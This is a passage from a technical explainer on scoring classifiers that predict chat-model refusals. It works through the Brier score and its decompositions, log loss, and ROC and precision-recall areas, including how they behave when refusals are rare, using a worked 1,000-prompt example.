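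The second pass can inflate the index. If a model still gives no answer, the grader counts the reply as wrong, which adds to the "refused and wrong" cell. Pan and colleagues say that the method needs models that can follow an instruction to answer, and that the index needs larger data sets than accuracy does. They also warn that the index may not carry over to refusals for safety reasons. The second pass grades replies against a right answer, which a request for instructions on building a weapon doesn't have. A safety version would therefore need a separate measure of harm, and a model that would answer when told to.

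## Computing the Brier score and splitting it into parts

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions, while a reliability diagram shows how far they are from the observed rates. The Brier score responds to both. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with a refusal coded as 1 and an answer as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum over prompts of (predicted probability − outcome)²

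A prompt that the classifier scores 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the model refuses and 0.81 if it answers. In the 1,000-prompt example, the model refused 80 of the 100 prompts scored 0.9, so this group adds 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 = 17. The other four groups add 21, 30, 25 and 29. The sum is 122, and dividing it by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.1220. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one that was always certain and always wrong would score 1.

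Glenn Brier introduced the score in 1950 to check weather forecasts. His original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, here refusal and answer, so it is twice as large. The example would score 0.2440 on that scale. Two papers that use different versions can therefore report scores that differ by a factor of two for the same results.

### Why the true probability has the lowest expected loss

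Suppose the chat model refuses a certain prompt with probability q and the classifier predicts x. The squared error is (1 − x)² with probability q and x² with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

Both sides multiply out to x² − 2qx + q. The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the prediction, and (x − q)² is zero only when x = q. The expected loss is therefore lowest only when the classifier predicts the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

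Absolute error is not a proper score. Its expected loss is q(1 − x) + (1 − q)x, so for a prompt with q = 0.3, predicting 0.3 gives an expected loss of 0.42, while predicting 0 gives only 0.30. A team that chose classifiers by absolute error would favour ones that push every probability to 0 or 1. Prati and Johari (2026) show in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that if the loss is a power of the absolute error, with an exponent of at least 1, only the square is proper.

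The Brier score also penalizes false certainty. When every prediction is 0 or 1, the score is the share of wrong forecasts. The prompt classifier of Reuter and Schulze was right 75.9% of the time, so its yes-or-no forecasts have a Brier score of 0.241. ChatGPT refused about 31% of those questions, and a constant prediction of 0.31 would have scored better, at 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.214. The classifier clearly carried some information, but presenting its forecasts as certain raised the Brier score by more than that information lowered it.

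### Deriving the three parts

Allan Murphy published the standard three-part split in 1973, refining earlier versions by himself and others. It needs little more than the formula above. Take a bin in which all n_b prompts have the same prediction p_b, and let r_b be the observed refusal rate. A share r_b of these prompts has a squared error of (1 − p_b)² and the rest have p_b², so the bin's mean squared error is

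r_b(1 − p_b)² + (1 − r_b)p_b² = (p_b − r_b)² + r_b(1 − r_b)

We then average over the bins, weighting each by its share of the prompts, n_b/N. The first term becomes the weighted average of the squared gap between prediction and refusal rate, which is the miscalibration term.

The second term, r_b(1 − r_b), equals r_b − r_b². The weighted average of r_b is the base rate π. The weighted average of r_b² is π² plus the variance of the bin rates around π. The second term therefore averages to π(1 − π) minus that variance, and

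Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

where

miscalibration = sum of (n_b/N) × (p_b − r_b)²

resolution = sum of (n_b/N) × (r_b − π)²

uncertainty = π(1 − π)

Many papers call the first term "reliability", which is confusing because a low value is good. Resolution measures how far the refusal rates in the bins are from the base rate, so a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no classifier can change it.

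| Prediction | Refusal rate | Share of prompts | Added to miscalibration | Added to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.0018 | 0.0145 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.0045 | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0008 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0084 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.0348 |
| All | 0.21 | 1 | 0.0153 | 0.0592 |

Uncertainty is 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.1659, so the Brier score is 0.0153 − 0.0592 + 0.1659 = 0.1220, as before. The classifier is most useful in the top bin, which holds a tenth of the prompts but accounts for 59% of the resolution. The bins at 0.3 and 0.5 together account for less than 3%, because their refusal rates are close to the base rate. The square root of the miscalibration term is 0.12, which is on the same scale as the ECE of 0.11. It is slightly larger because squaring gives big gaps more weight.

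If the team replaced each prediction with its bin's refusal rate, miscalibration would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.1067. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) derives the split from differences between Brier scores. Miscalibration is the score of the original predictions minus the recalibrated score, 0.1220 − 0.1067. Resolution is the score of a constant forecast at the base rate minus the recalibrated score, 0.1659 − 0.1067.

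Resolution doesn't depend on whether higher predictions go with higher refusal rates. Prati and Johari point out that a classifier that predicts 1 for every answered prompt and 0 for every refused one has the highest possible resolution, although its miscalibration is 1. Exchanging the refusal counts of the bins at 0.5 and 0.7, as in the discussion of rank correlation, leaves resolution at 0.0592 but raises miscalibration from 0.0153 to 0.0233.

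### Why a lower Brier score need not mean better calibration

The Brier score reflects resolution and uncertainty as well as calibration, but papers often present it as a measure of calibration. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (Khaleghpour and McKinney, 2026) states that "lower values indicate better calibration". Prati and Johari mention resolution and uncertainty, but at one point they too equate poor calibration with a high Brier score.

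The 1,000-prompt example disproves the statement. A constant prediction of 0.21 is perfectly calibrated on these prompts and scores 0.1659, whereas the classifier is miscalibrated in every bin and scores 0.1220. The classifier's score is lower because its resolution exceeds its miscalibration.

The same thing can happen when someone combines two good classifiers. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a small example, adapted here to refusals. Two classifiers each predict either 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally common. The model never refuses when both predict 0.25, always refuses when both predict 0.75, and refuses half the time when they disagree. Each classifier is perfectly calibrated by itself and has a Brier score of 0.1875. Their average is miscalibrated, since it predicts 0.25 for prompts that the model never refuses and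 0.75 for prompts that it always refuses. Its Brier score is still lower, at 0.1563, because averaging increased resolution by 0.0625 and miscalibration by only 0.0313.

A classifier can also have a low Brier score but discriminate poorly, or have a high score and discriminate well. Suppose a classifier predicts 0.55 for every prompt that the model will refuse and 0.45 for every other prompt. It separates the two groups perfectly, but each prediction is off by 0.45, so its Brier score is 0.2025, worse than the 0.1659 of the constant forecast, which doesn't separate them at all. When the classifier's score is split, resolution is 0.1659, the highest value possible at this base rate, but miscalibration is 0.2025. Replacing 0.55 with 1 and 0.45 with 0 would reduce the score to zero. Prati and Johari also construct two sets of twelve predictions with the same Brier score, 0.271, whose AUROCs,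 averaged over three labels, are 0.72 and 0.44.

A lower Brier score means better calibration when two sets of predictions group the same prompts together in bins. Resolution and uncertainty are then the same for both sets, so any difference in the Brier score comes from miscalibration. A common example is comparing a score before and after recalibration, provided that recalibration doesn't merge different scores.

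### Skill and the base rate

The Brier score depends heavily on the base rate. On a test set where the model refuses 1% of prompts, a constant prediction of 0.01 scores 0.0099, which looks excellent next to 0.1220. The Brier skill score puts the result on a common footing by comparing it with the constant forecast:

skill = 1 − Brier score / uncertainty = (resolution − miscalibration) / uncertainty

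In the example, skill is 1 − 0.1220/0.1659 = 0.26, so the classifier removes 26% of the constant forecast's loss. It would remove 36% after recalibration. Skill is zero for the constant forecast and negative whenever miscalibration exceeds resolution. The classifier that predicts only 0.45 and 0.55 has a skill of −0.22.

When the mix of prompts changes, the Brier score can improve while skill gets worse. If 90% of real requests scored 0.1, as in the earlier reweighting of the example, the Brier score would fall from 0.122 to 0.058. A constant forecast of the new base rate, 7.4%, would score 0.069, so skill would drop from 0.26 to 0.15. The Brier score would improve because most of the prompts were now easy, even though the classifier had not changed.

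The constant forecast in this formula uses the base rate of the test set, which nobody knows in advance. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, evaluate thunderstorm forecasts for Australia's weather bureau and add a second benchmark based on long-term averages, which a forecaster would already have. For refusals, the rate in last month's logs could be the second benchmark.

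Prati and Johari study a different way of dealing with the base rate, which is to average the squared errors separately for refused and answered prompts. In the example these averages are 0.208 and 0.099, and the Brier score is their mixture:

0.21 × 0.208 + 0.79 × 0.099 = 0.122

If refusals became rarer but the scores kept the same distribution within each group, the two averages would not change. With 5% refusals, the Brier score would fall to 0.105, still more than twice the constant forecast's 0.0475. Prati and Johari prove that a measure computed from the base rate and these two averages is unaffected by such a shift only if it does not depend on the base rate. The proof is sound and simple, because the base rate can vary freely while the averages stay fixed.

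The two averages are useful for comparing test sets, but they don't measure calibration alone. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, yet its averages are 0.624 and 0.044. Weighting the two averages equally also gives an improper score, as Prati and Johari warn. At a base rate of 0.21, a prediction of 0.5 minimises the expected equally weighted loss for a prompt with a 21% chance of refusal.

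### When predictions differ within a bin

The derivation assumed that every prompt in a bin has the same prediction. Most scores vary continuously, so meeting this assumption can require a separate bin for each prompt. Every bin then has a refusal rate of 0 or 1, so resolution equals uncertainty and miscalibration equals the whole Brier score, however good or bad the classifier is.

With wider bins, the three parts computed from bin averages generally don't add up to the Brier score. They add up to the score of a cruder classifier that predicts the average for everyone in the bin. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, account for the difference with two more terms:

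Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

The within-bin variance is the average squared difference between each prediction and the mean prediction in its bin. The within-bin covariance is twice the average of (prediction − bin mean prediction) × (outcome − bin refusal rate), and it is positive when higher predictions go with more refusals inside the bins.

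Suppose the team merges the bins at 0.7 and 0.9. The merged bin has 200 prompts, a mean prediction of 0.8 and a refusal rate of 0.65. Miscalibration is now 0.0148 and resolution 0.0547, so the three parts add up to 0.1260 instead of 0.1220. The predictions in the merged bin lie 0.1 from their mean, which gives a within-bin variance of 0.0020. The covariance term is 0.0060, and 0.1260 + 0.0020 − 0.0060 = 0.1220.

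In this case the three parts overstate the loss because they leave out how well the classifier separates the prompts scored 0.7 from those scored 0.9. They can also understate it, as in the earlier bin where the model refused 30 of the 50 prompts scored 0.45 and 20 of the 50 scored 0.55. There the covariance term is negative, and the true mean squared error is 0.2625, while the bin averages give 0.2500. A report that splits a continuous score by bins should therefore print the two extra terms, or at least the full Brier score, next to the three parts.

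### Sampling bias in the parts

The finite-sample bias that Ferro and Fricker studied affects resolution as well as the miscalibration term. Chance spreads the bin rates further from the base rate, so the resolution estimate is usually too high as well.

Small test sets tend to make a classifier look both worse calibrated and better at separating prompts than it is. If the example's refusal rates were the true ones and the team tested only 100 prompts, with a tenth as many in each bin, miscalibration would average 0.023 instead of 0.015, and resolution 0.066 instead of 0.059. The Brier score would still average 0.122, because the errors in its parts cancel.

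The earlier correction for squared gaps extends to all three parts. Let D be the average of r_b(1 − r_b)/(n_b − 1) over the bins, weighted by their shares of the prompts, and let u = π(1 − π)/(N − 1), which corrects the smaller error in the uncertainty term. Then

corrected miscalibration = miscalibration − D

corrected resolution = resolution − D + u

corrected uncertainty = uncertainty + u

| | Standard estimate | Corrected estimate |
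|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.0153 | 0.0145 |
| Resolution | 0.0592 | 0.0586 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1659 | 0.1661 |
| Brier score | 0.1220 | 0.1220 |

The corrections are small with 1,000 prompts. When many bins hold only a few prompts each, the corrections can be larger than the miscalibration itself, and the corrected value can be negative. A negative value means only that the gaps were smaller than chance would usually produce. The formula needs at least two prompts in every bin.

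You can also directly calculate how much miscalibration a perfectly calibrated score would show on average. It is the sum of p_b(1 − p_b) over the bins, divided by N. For the five predictions in the example, this is 0.00085, and the measured miscalibration, 0.0153, is 18 times as large.

### The CORP split

CORP, the isotonic method behind the bin-free reliability diagram, also provides a split. Dimitriadis and colleagues calculate the mean score three times: for the original predictions, for the predictions after isotonic recalibration, and for a constant forecast at the base rate. Then

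miscalibration = original − recalibrated

discrimination = constant − recalibrated

uncertainty = constant

The first part minus the second plus the third equals the original score, so the split is exact even for continuous predictions. The first two parts cannot be negative, because the original predictions and the constant forecast are both non-decreasing curves, and no such curve has a smaller squared error than the isotonic fit.

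In the 1,000-prompt example, the isotonic fit leaves the observed rates unchanged, so the CORP split gives the same values as Murphy's: 0.0153, 0.0592 and 0.1659. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the two splits always match when the observed rates never fall as the score rises.

They differ when the rate falls from one bin to the next. If the counts at 0.5 and 0.7 are swapped, the Brier score is 0.1300 and the isotonic fit gives both bins a rate of 0.40.

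| Counts exchanged | Murphy | CORP |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.0233 | 0.0213 |
| Resolution or discrimination | 0.0592 | 0.0572 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1659 | 0.1659 |

Murphy's split counts the separation between the two bins as discrimination and their reversed order as miscalibration, while CORP counts neither. Prati and Johari prove that neither CORP part can exceed its counterpart in Murphy's split. Their proof relies on Murphy's bin rates having the smallest squared error of any function of the score, whether or not it is increasing. They also note that CORP's miscalibration can differ from the mean squared distance between the predictions and the fitted curve. Here the miscalibration is 0.0213 and the distance is 0.0173.

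Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the split to their 86 days of rain forecasts for Niamey. The last column shows the Brier score each forecast would have had after recalibration on the same days.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble of weather simulations | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Reference based on past rainfall | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
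| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.188 |

The ensemble has the worst Brier score, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast, yet it discriminates better than two of the three forecasts it was compared with. The Brier score alone would lead a team to discard the ensemble, but the split suggests recalibrating it first. However, 86 days are too few to be confident about differences of 0.01 between the forecasts.

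Loveday and colleagues plot such results with miscalibration on one axis and discrimination on the other, one point per forecast. When there are many classifiers, this plot is easier to read than a table. CORP does not remove the sampling bias. Its miscalibration term is never negative, so chance errors make it positive on average even for a perfectly calibrated score.

### Information lost between the prompt and the score

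After recalibration, the example still has a Brier score of 0.1067. Part of this loss is due to the chat model's randomness, which no classifier can predict. The rest arises because the classifier gives the same score to prompts with different chances of refusal. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call this part the grouping loss.

Let q be the true refusal probability of a prompt and c the average of q over all prompts with the same score s. Then

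expected Brier score = average of (s − c)² + average of (c − q)² + average of q(1 − q)

The three terms are miscalibration, grouping loss and the loss from random replies. In the paper's example, half the cases have q = 0.9 and half have q = 0.1, and the classifier gives all of them 0.5. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but grouping loss makes up 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25. The other 0.09 is the unavoidable loss from random replies.

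The proof uses the step from Murphy's split twice, first comparing the score with the average q in its group and then comparing that average with each prompt's own q. The cross terms vanish because deviations from a group's average sum to zero. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove a version for every proper score, and their proof is also sound. Their version extends older work, including Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), which generalised the three-part split from the Brier score to all proper scores.

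Recalibration can't reduce grouping loss because it uses only the score. In simulations with known probabilities, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that recalibration brought miscalibration close to zero but left grouping loss almost unchanged. Giving the classifier a second input variable reduced grouping loss substantially, and rounding its scores to a few levels increased it. A team whose loss is mostly grouping loss therefore needs a better classifier rather than recalibration.

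They also state that a recalibration curve that never falls preserves AUROC, apart from the handling of ties, but ties can change AUROC a great deal. A flat curve never falls, and it would turn every prediction in the example into the same number, which lowers AUROC from 0.856 to 0.5. Only a curve that rises strictly over the scores in use is certain to preserve AUROC.

In most fields nobody can observe q, so estimating grouping loss requires a second, stronger model. With refusals, a team can instead send each prompt twice. Two independent replies to a prompt differ in outcome with probability 2q(1 − q), so half the share of prompts with differing outcomes estimates the loss from random replies. If 6% of the 1,000 prompts gave one refusal and one answer, that loss would be about 0.03, and the remaining 0.077 of the recalibrated score would be grouping loss.

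### Log loss and confident errors

Log loss is the main alternative to the Brier score and is also strictly proper. For each prompt, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the actual outcome. The 1,000-prompt example has a log loss of 0.395, compared with 0.514 for the constant forecast. The CORP split also applies to log loss and gives a miscalibration of 0.046, a discrimination of 0.165 and an uncertainty of 0.514.

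The two scores differ most on confident errors. If the model refuses a prompt with a predicted risk of 0.1, the squared error is 0.81 and the log loss is 2.3. With a predicted risk of one in a million, the squared error rises only to about 1, but the log loss rises to 13.8. Changing one refused prompt in the example from 0.1 to one in a million would raise the Brier score from 0.1220 to 0.1222 and the log loss from 0.395 to 0.407. A prediction of exactly zero would make the log loss infinite, regardless of the other 999 prompts.

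This can easily happen after isotonic recalibration, which assigns a probability of zero to the lowest scores if the model refused none of the calibration prompts with those scores. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated four credit-risk classifiers with a non-decreasing curve, then tested them on new cases.

| Classifier | Brier score, before and after | Log loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|
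| Logistic regression | 0.19, 0.18 | 0.73, 0.55 |
| Random forest | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.52, 0.63 |
| Average of the two | 0.17, 0.18 | 0.52, 0.75 |
| Trained combination of the two | 0.17, 0.18 | 0.52, 0.63 |

Log loss became much worse for three of the four, while the Brier score barely changed. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado attribute the worse log loss to distortions from fitting the curve to limited data. A few probabilities close to 0 or 1 would produce this pattern, though the averages alone are not enough to confirm it.

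The choice between the Brier score and log loss depends on which errors matter. Suppose an operator sends a request to a human whenever its predicted refusal risk exceeds a threshold t. Suppose also that a missed refusal carries a penalty of 1 − t and a needless referral a penalty of t, which makes t the right threshold. The Brier score is twice the average of the total penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Loveday and colleagues describe this as weighting all decision thresholds equally, whereas log loss puts heavy weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Log loss weights each threshold in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. This makes log loss the better choice when an operator needs to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand. For decisions in the middle of the scale, the Brier score is safer because a single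 extreme prediction cannot dominate it.

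## Measuring discrimination with ROC and precision–recall curves

The Brier score and log loss both mix discrimination with calibration. To measure discrimination alone, researchers set a threshold and forecast "refused" for every prompt that scores at or above it. They count the right and wrong forecasts as they lower the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom, then use the counts to plot the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve and the precision–recall curve. The areas under these curves can rank two classifiers in opposite orders, and researchers have argued for two decades about which area to use when the outcome is rare.

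### From thresholds to curves

Take refusal as the positive class, and say that the classifier flags a prompt when its score reaches the threshold. Then

true-positive rate = flagged refusals / all refusals

false-positive rate = flagged answers / all answers

precision = flagged refusals / all flagged prompts

Recall is another name for the true-positive rate. In the 1,000-prompt example, the chat model refused 210 prompts and answered 790, and the classifier's five scores give five thresholds:

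| Threshold | Refusals flagged | Answers flagged | True-positive rate (recall) | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 0.381 | 0.025 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 130 | 70 | 0.619 | 0.089 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 140 | 0.762 | 0.177 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 190 | 310 | 0.905 | 0.392 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 210 | 790 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 flags another 100 prompts, half of them refusals. Recall rises from 0.381 to 0.619, and precision falls from 0.80 to 0.65.

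The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It starts at (0, 0), where the classifier flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. A good classifier's curve passes close to the top left corner, while random scores give a curve along the diagonal. The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall, and an ideal curve reaches the top right corner.

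In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) prove that on a fixed test set, each point on a classifier's ROC curve corresponds to exactly one point on its precision–recall curve, and vice versa, except where recall is zero. They also prove that if one classifier's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, its precision–recall curve is nowhere below the other's either. The areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves can therefore rank two classifiers differently only if the classifiers' curves cross.

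### AUROC as a count of pairs

The example has 210 × 790 = 165,900 pairs of one refused and one answered prompt. The refused prompt has the higher score in 131,500 pairs, and the two scores are equal in 20,900. Counting each tie as half a win gives 131,500 + 10,450 = 141,950, so

AUROC = 141,950 / 165,900 = 0.856

This doesn't mean that 86% of the classifier's forecasts are right, because AUROC is a share of pairs and involves no particular threshold.

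Joining the ROC points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives the same 0.856. Straight lines are valid because, as Davis and Goadrich explain, choosing randomly between two thresholds with the right probabilities can achieve any point on the line between them. Ties get half credit for the same reason, since breaking a tie at random would put the refused prompt first half the time.

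The treatment of ties can change the AUROC a great deal when a classifier gives only a few different scores. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, describe three options, which amount to counting each tie as a win, a loss or half a win. The example's AUROC would be 0.919 with ties as wins and 0.793 with ties as losses. They note that plotting tools normally use either the average or the lower value, so two programs can report different AUROCs for the same data.

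AUROC can also be written as an average over refused prompts, as Prati and Johari do. Each refused prompt contributes the share of answered prompts that score below it, with ties counting half. The 80 refused prompts at 0.9 outscore 98.7% of the answered prompts, while the 20 at 0.1 outscore only 30.4%. These 20 are less than a tenth of the refusals, but they account for almost half of the gap between the AUROC of 0.856 and a perfect 1.

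### Recalibration and ranking

Dimitriadis and colleagues use the ROC curve to show discrimination alone because, like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores. The precision–recall curve also depends only on this order, so a strictly increasing recalibration changes neither curve.

This holds only when one curve adjusts all the scores. Suppose the team recalibrates each topic separately. Weapons prompts that score 0.5 have a refusal rate of 60%, and medical prompts that score 0.6 have a rate of 20%. After recalibration, the weapons prompts rank above the medical ones, although the order within each topic hasn't changed. Tae and Lee (2026), in *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection*, use this effect deliberately in search systems. They fit a separate non-decreasing curve for each predicted label, and the new order better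 identifies which predictions are likely to be wrong. A change in AUROC after recalibration by topic therefore doesn't indicate a programming error.

### Average precision and straight lines

The usual summary of the precision–recall curve is average precision. It multiplies the precision at each threshold by the increase in recall since the previous threshold, and adds up the results. In the example, the five thresholds add 80, 50, 30, 30 and 20 refusals, so

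average precision = (80 × 0.80 + 50 × 0.65 + 30 × 0.533 + 30 × 0.38 + 20 × 0.21) / 210 = 0.610

Average precision, like AUROC, is an average over refused prompts, but the value averaged for each one is the precision among all prompts that scored at least as high. A classifier that gave every prompt the same score would have an average precision of 0.21, the base rate, so the baseline for 0.610 is 0.21, whereas the baseline for AUROC is always 0.5.

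Some programs join the precision–recall points with straight lines, as for the ROC curve, and compute the area underneath. If the first segment is flat at a precision of 0.80, the area in the example is 0.655 instead of 0.610. Part of this increase is spurious, because no classifier can follow the straight lines. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and someone also flags a random half of the 500 prompts that score 0.1. This adds 10 refusals and 240 answers, bringing the totals to 200 and 550, so precision is 200/750 = 0.27. At the same recall, precision on the straight line between the points for thresholds 0.3 and 0.1 is 0.295.

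Davis and Goadrich give the right way to fill the gap, which is to interpolate the counts. Let one threshold flag TP_A refusals and FP_A answers, and let the next flag TP_B and FP_B. After x more refusals, the number of flagged answers has grown in proportion, and

precision = (TP_A + x) / (TP_A + x + FP_A + x × (FP_B − FP_A)/(TP_B − TP_A))

In the example, the area under this curve is 0.646. Average precision is even lower because it uses only the five real thresholds and gives each group of tied prompts the precision at the end of the group. With few ties, the two methods give nearly the same value.

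Connecting points on a precision–recall curve with straight lines can greatly overestimate the area under the curve when the points are far apart. Davis and Goadrich describe a data set with 433 positive and 56,164 negative cases, where the only point between the two ends of the curve has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, while correct interpolation gives 0.031.

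The curve's starting point also affects the area. If a program starts the curve at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, joining the points with straight lines gives a PR-AUC of 0.693 for the example. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, warn about such discrepancies between programs (AUPRC is another name for PR-AUC). Naming the method along with the number helps readers tell whether a higher value comes from a better classifier or from the way the area was calculated.

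### The positive class

Either refusals or answers can be the positive class. To find prompts that the model will answer, one would treat answers as positive and start from the lowest scores. The 500 prompts with a score of 0.1 include 480 answers, a precision of 0.96, and continuing up the scale gives an average precision of 0.937. This looks far more impressive than the 0.610 for refusals, even with the same classifier and prompts, mainly because the baseline has risen from 0.21 to 0.79.

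AUROC is 0.856 whichever class is treated as positive, because reversing both the classes and the direction of the scores keeps every correctly ordered pair correctly ordered. If a programmer reverses the classes but forgets to reverse the scores, AUROC becomes 0.144, which makes the mistake easy to notice. An average precision of 0.937 doesn't show which class was treated as positive, so a report has to state the positive class and its base rate.

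### When refusals become rarer

Precision depends on the base rate π as well as on the two rates of the ROC curve:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose only 2% of requests in real traffic end in refusal, but the scores of refused prompts keep the same distribution, and so do those of answered prompts. Both rates stay the same at every threshold, and precision falls sharply:

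| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision, 21% refusals | Precision, 2% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.381 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.619 | 0.089 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.177 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.905 | 0.392 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Out of 100,000 such requests, the model would refuse 2,000. The top threshold would flag about 762 of those refusals along with 2,481 requests that the model would answer. AUROC would stay at 0.856, and average precision would fall from 0.610 to 0.139.

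No simple correction for the baseline can remove average precision's dependence on the base rate for every classifier, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of the curve. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tried subtracting the baseline, dividing by it, and rescaling so that the baseline becomes 0 and perfection 1. None of these removed the dependence. In the example, subtracting changes the two results to 0.40 and 0.12, as if the classifier had become much worse, while dividing changes them to 2.9 and 7.0, as if it had become much better.

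AUROC stays constant as the base rate changes only if the mix of scores within each class stays the same. The earlier reweighting, which puts 90% of requests at a score of 0.1, lowers the base rate to 7.4% but also changes the mix of scores among refused prompts. Nearly half of them now have the lowest score, and AUROC drops to 0.73. A change in traffic can easily change this mix too, for example if users start asking about topics the classifier handles less well.

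### The dispute over rare outcomes

Davis and Goadrich favoured precision–recall curves for rare outcomes because a large increase in false positives barely changes the false-positive rate when there are many negative cases. In one of their examples, with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases, two classifiers have AUROCs of 0.813 and 0.875, but the areas under their precision–recall curves are 0.514 and 0.038 respectively. The first classifier ranks more than half of the positive cases near the top of its list, and the second does not.

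Saito and Rehmsmeier made the best-known argument for precision–recall curves. They simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC, 0.8, on 1,000 positive and 10,000 negative cases. When each finds half of the positives, the first also flags about 1,600 negatives, while the second flags about 625, based on the simulation's score distributions. Precision at that recall is 0.24 for the first and 0.44 for the second, a difference that AUROC doesn't show.

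They then retested five programs that search for genes for microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. One test set had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The program RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an area of only 0.054 under its precision–recall curve. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a larger precision–recall area, 0.106. Both areas are so small that neither program would be much use on such data without further checks, which is not apparent from RNAmicro's AUROC.

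Richardson and colleagues argue that the ROC curve describes the classifier, while precision also depends on the base rate of the data set. In their simulations, AUROC stayed the same whether 1%, 10% or 50% of the cases were positive, so a rare outcome does not inflate it. At the same point on a ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Their argument is right, and Saito and Rehmsmeier also found that AUROC does not change with the base rate, but the two groups disagree about whether this is an advantage. A researcher who compares classifiers across data sets needs a measure that stays constant, but an operator who has to read every flagged prompt needs the precision at the operator's own base rate.

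McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, attack the broader claim that PR-AUC is the better measure whenever the outcome is rare. They rewrite both areas as averages over positive cases. For refusals, and leaving ties aside,

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of prompts flagged)

where each refused prompt's own score serves as the threshold. The division by the share flagged makes false positives near the top of the list count for more. The base rate appears only as a constant that is the same for every classifier on the test set, so rarity alone is no reason to prefer one area.

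A list of ten prompts shows the difference in weighting. Suppose the model refuses only the prompts ranked second and tenth. Of the 16 pairs of one refused and one non-refused prompt, 7 are ordered correctly, so AUROC is 7/16. Swapping either the first two prompts or the last two corrects one more pair and raises AUROC to 8/16. Average precision starts at (1/2 + 2/10)/2 = 0.35. The swap at the top raises it to 0.60, but the swap at the bottom raises it only to 0.36.

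McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting a higher-ranked mistake always raises PR-AUC more. This is slightly too strong. If a refused prompt moves up from rank r to r − 1, and k of the top r prompts are refusals, its precision rises by

k/(r − 1) − k/r = k / (r × (r − 1))

The gain usually shrinks further down the list, but it can rise because k also grows. Suppose the model answers the nine highest-scoring prompts, refuses the next ten, answers the twentieth and refuses the twenty-first. Correcting the mistake at ranks 9 and 10 raises the refused prompt's precision by 0.011, while correcting the one at ranks 20 and 21 raises it by 0.026. The theorem does hold if precision never rises down the list, which is roughly true of most useful classifiers.

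PR-AUC's extra weight on the top of the ranking can favour some groups over others. If a chat model refuses many weapons prompts and few medical ones, weapons prompts will make up most of the top of the ranking. A team choosing between classifiers by PR-AUC will then tend to pick the one that sorts weapons prompts better, even if it sorts medical prompts worse. McDermott and colleagues prove a version of this for a classifier that is calibrated on the group with fewer positive cases, in the limit where that group has almost none.

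Their experiments give weaker support than the proof. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1% in two groups, improving a ranking step by step for PR-AUC helped the 5% group much more, and in one version AUROC fell in the 1% group. But each group had 200 cases in one version and 100 in the other, so the 1% group had only about two positive cases in the first and one in the second. On four real data sets, results were mixed where the groups' base rates were similar. The bias towards the group with more positives grew with the difference in base rates, with a rank correlation of 0.905 over eight comparisons.

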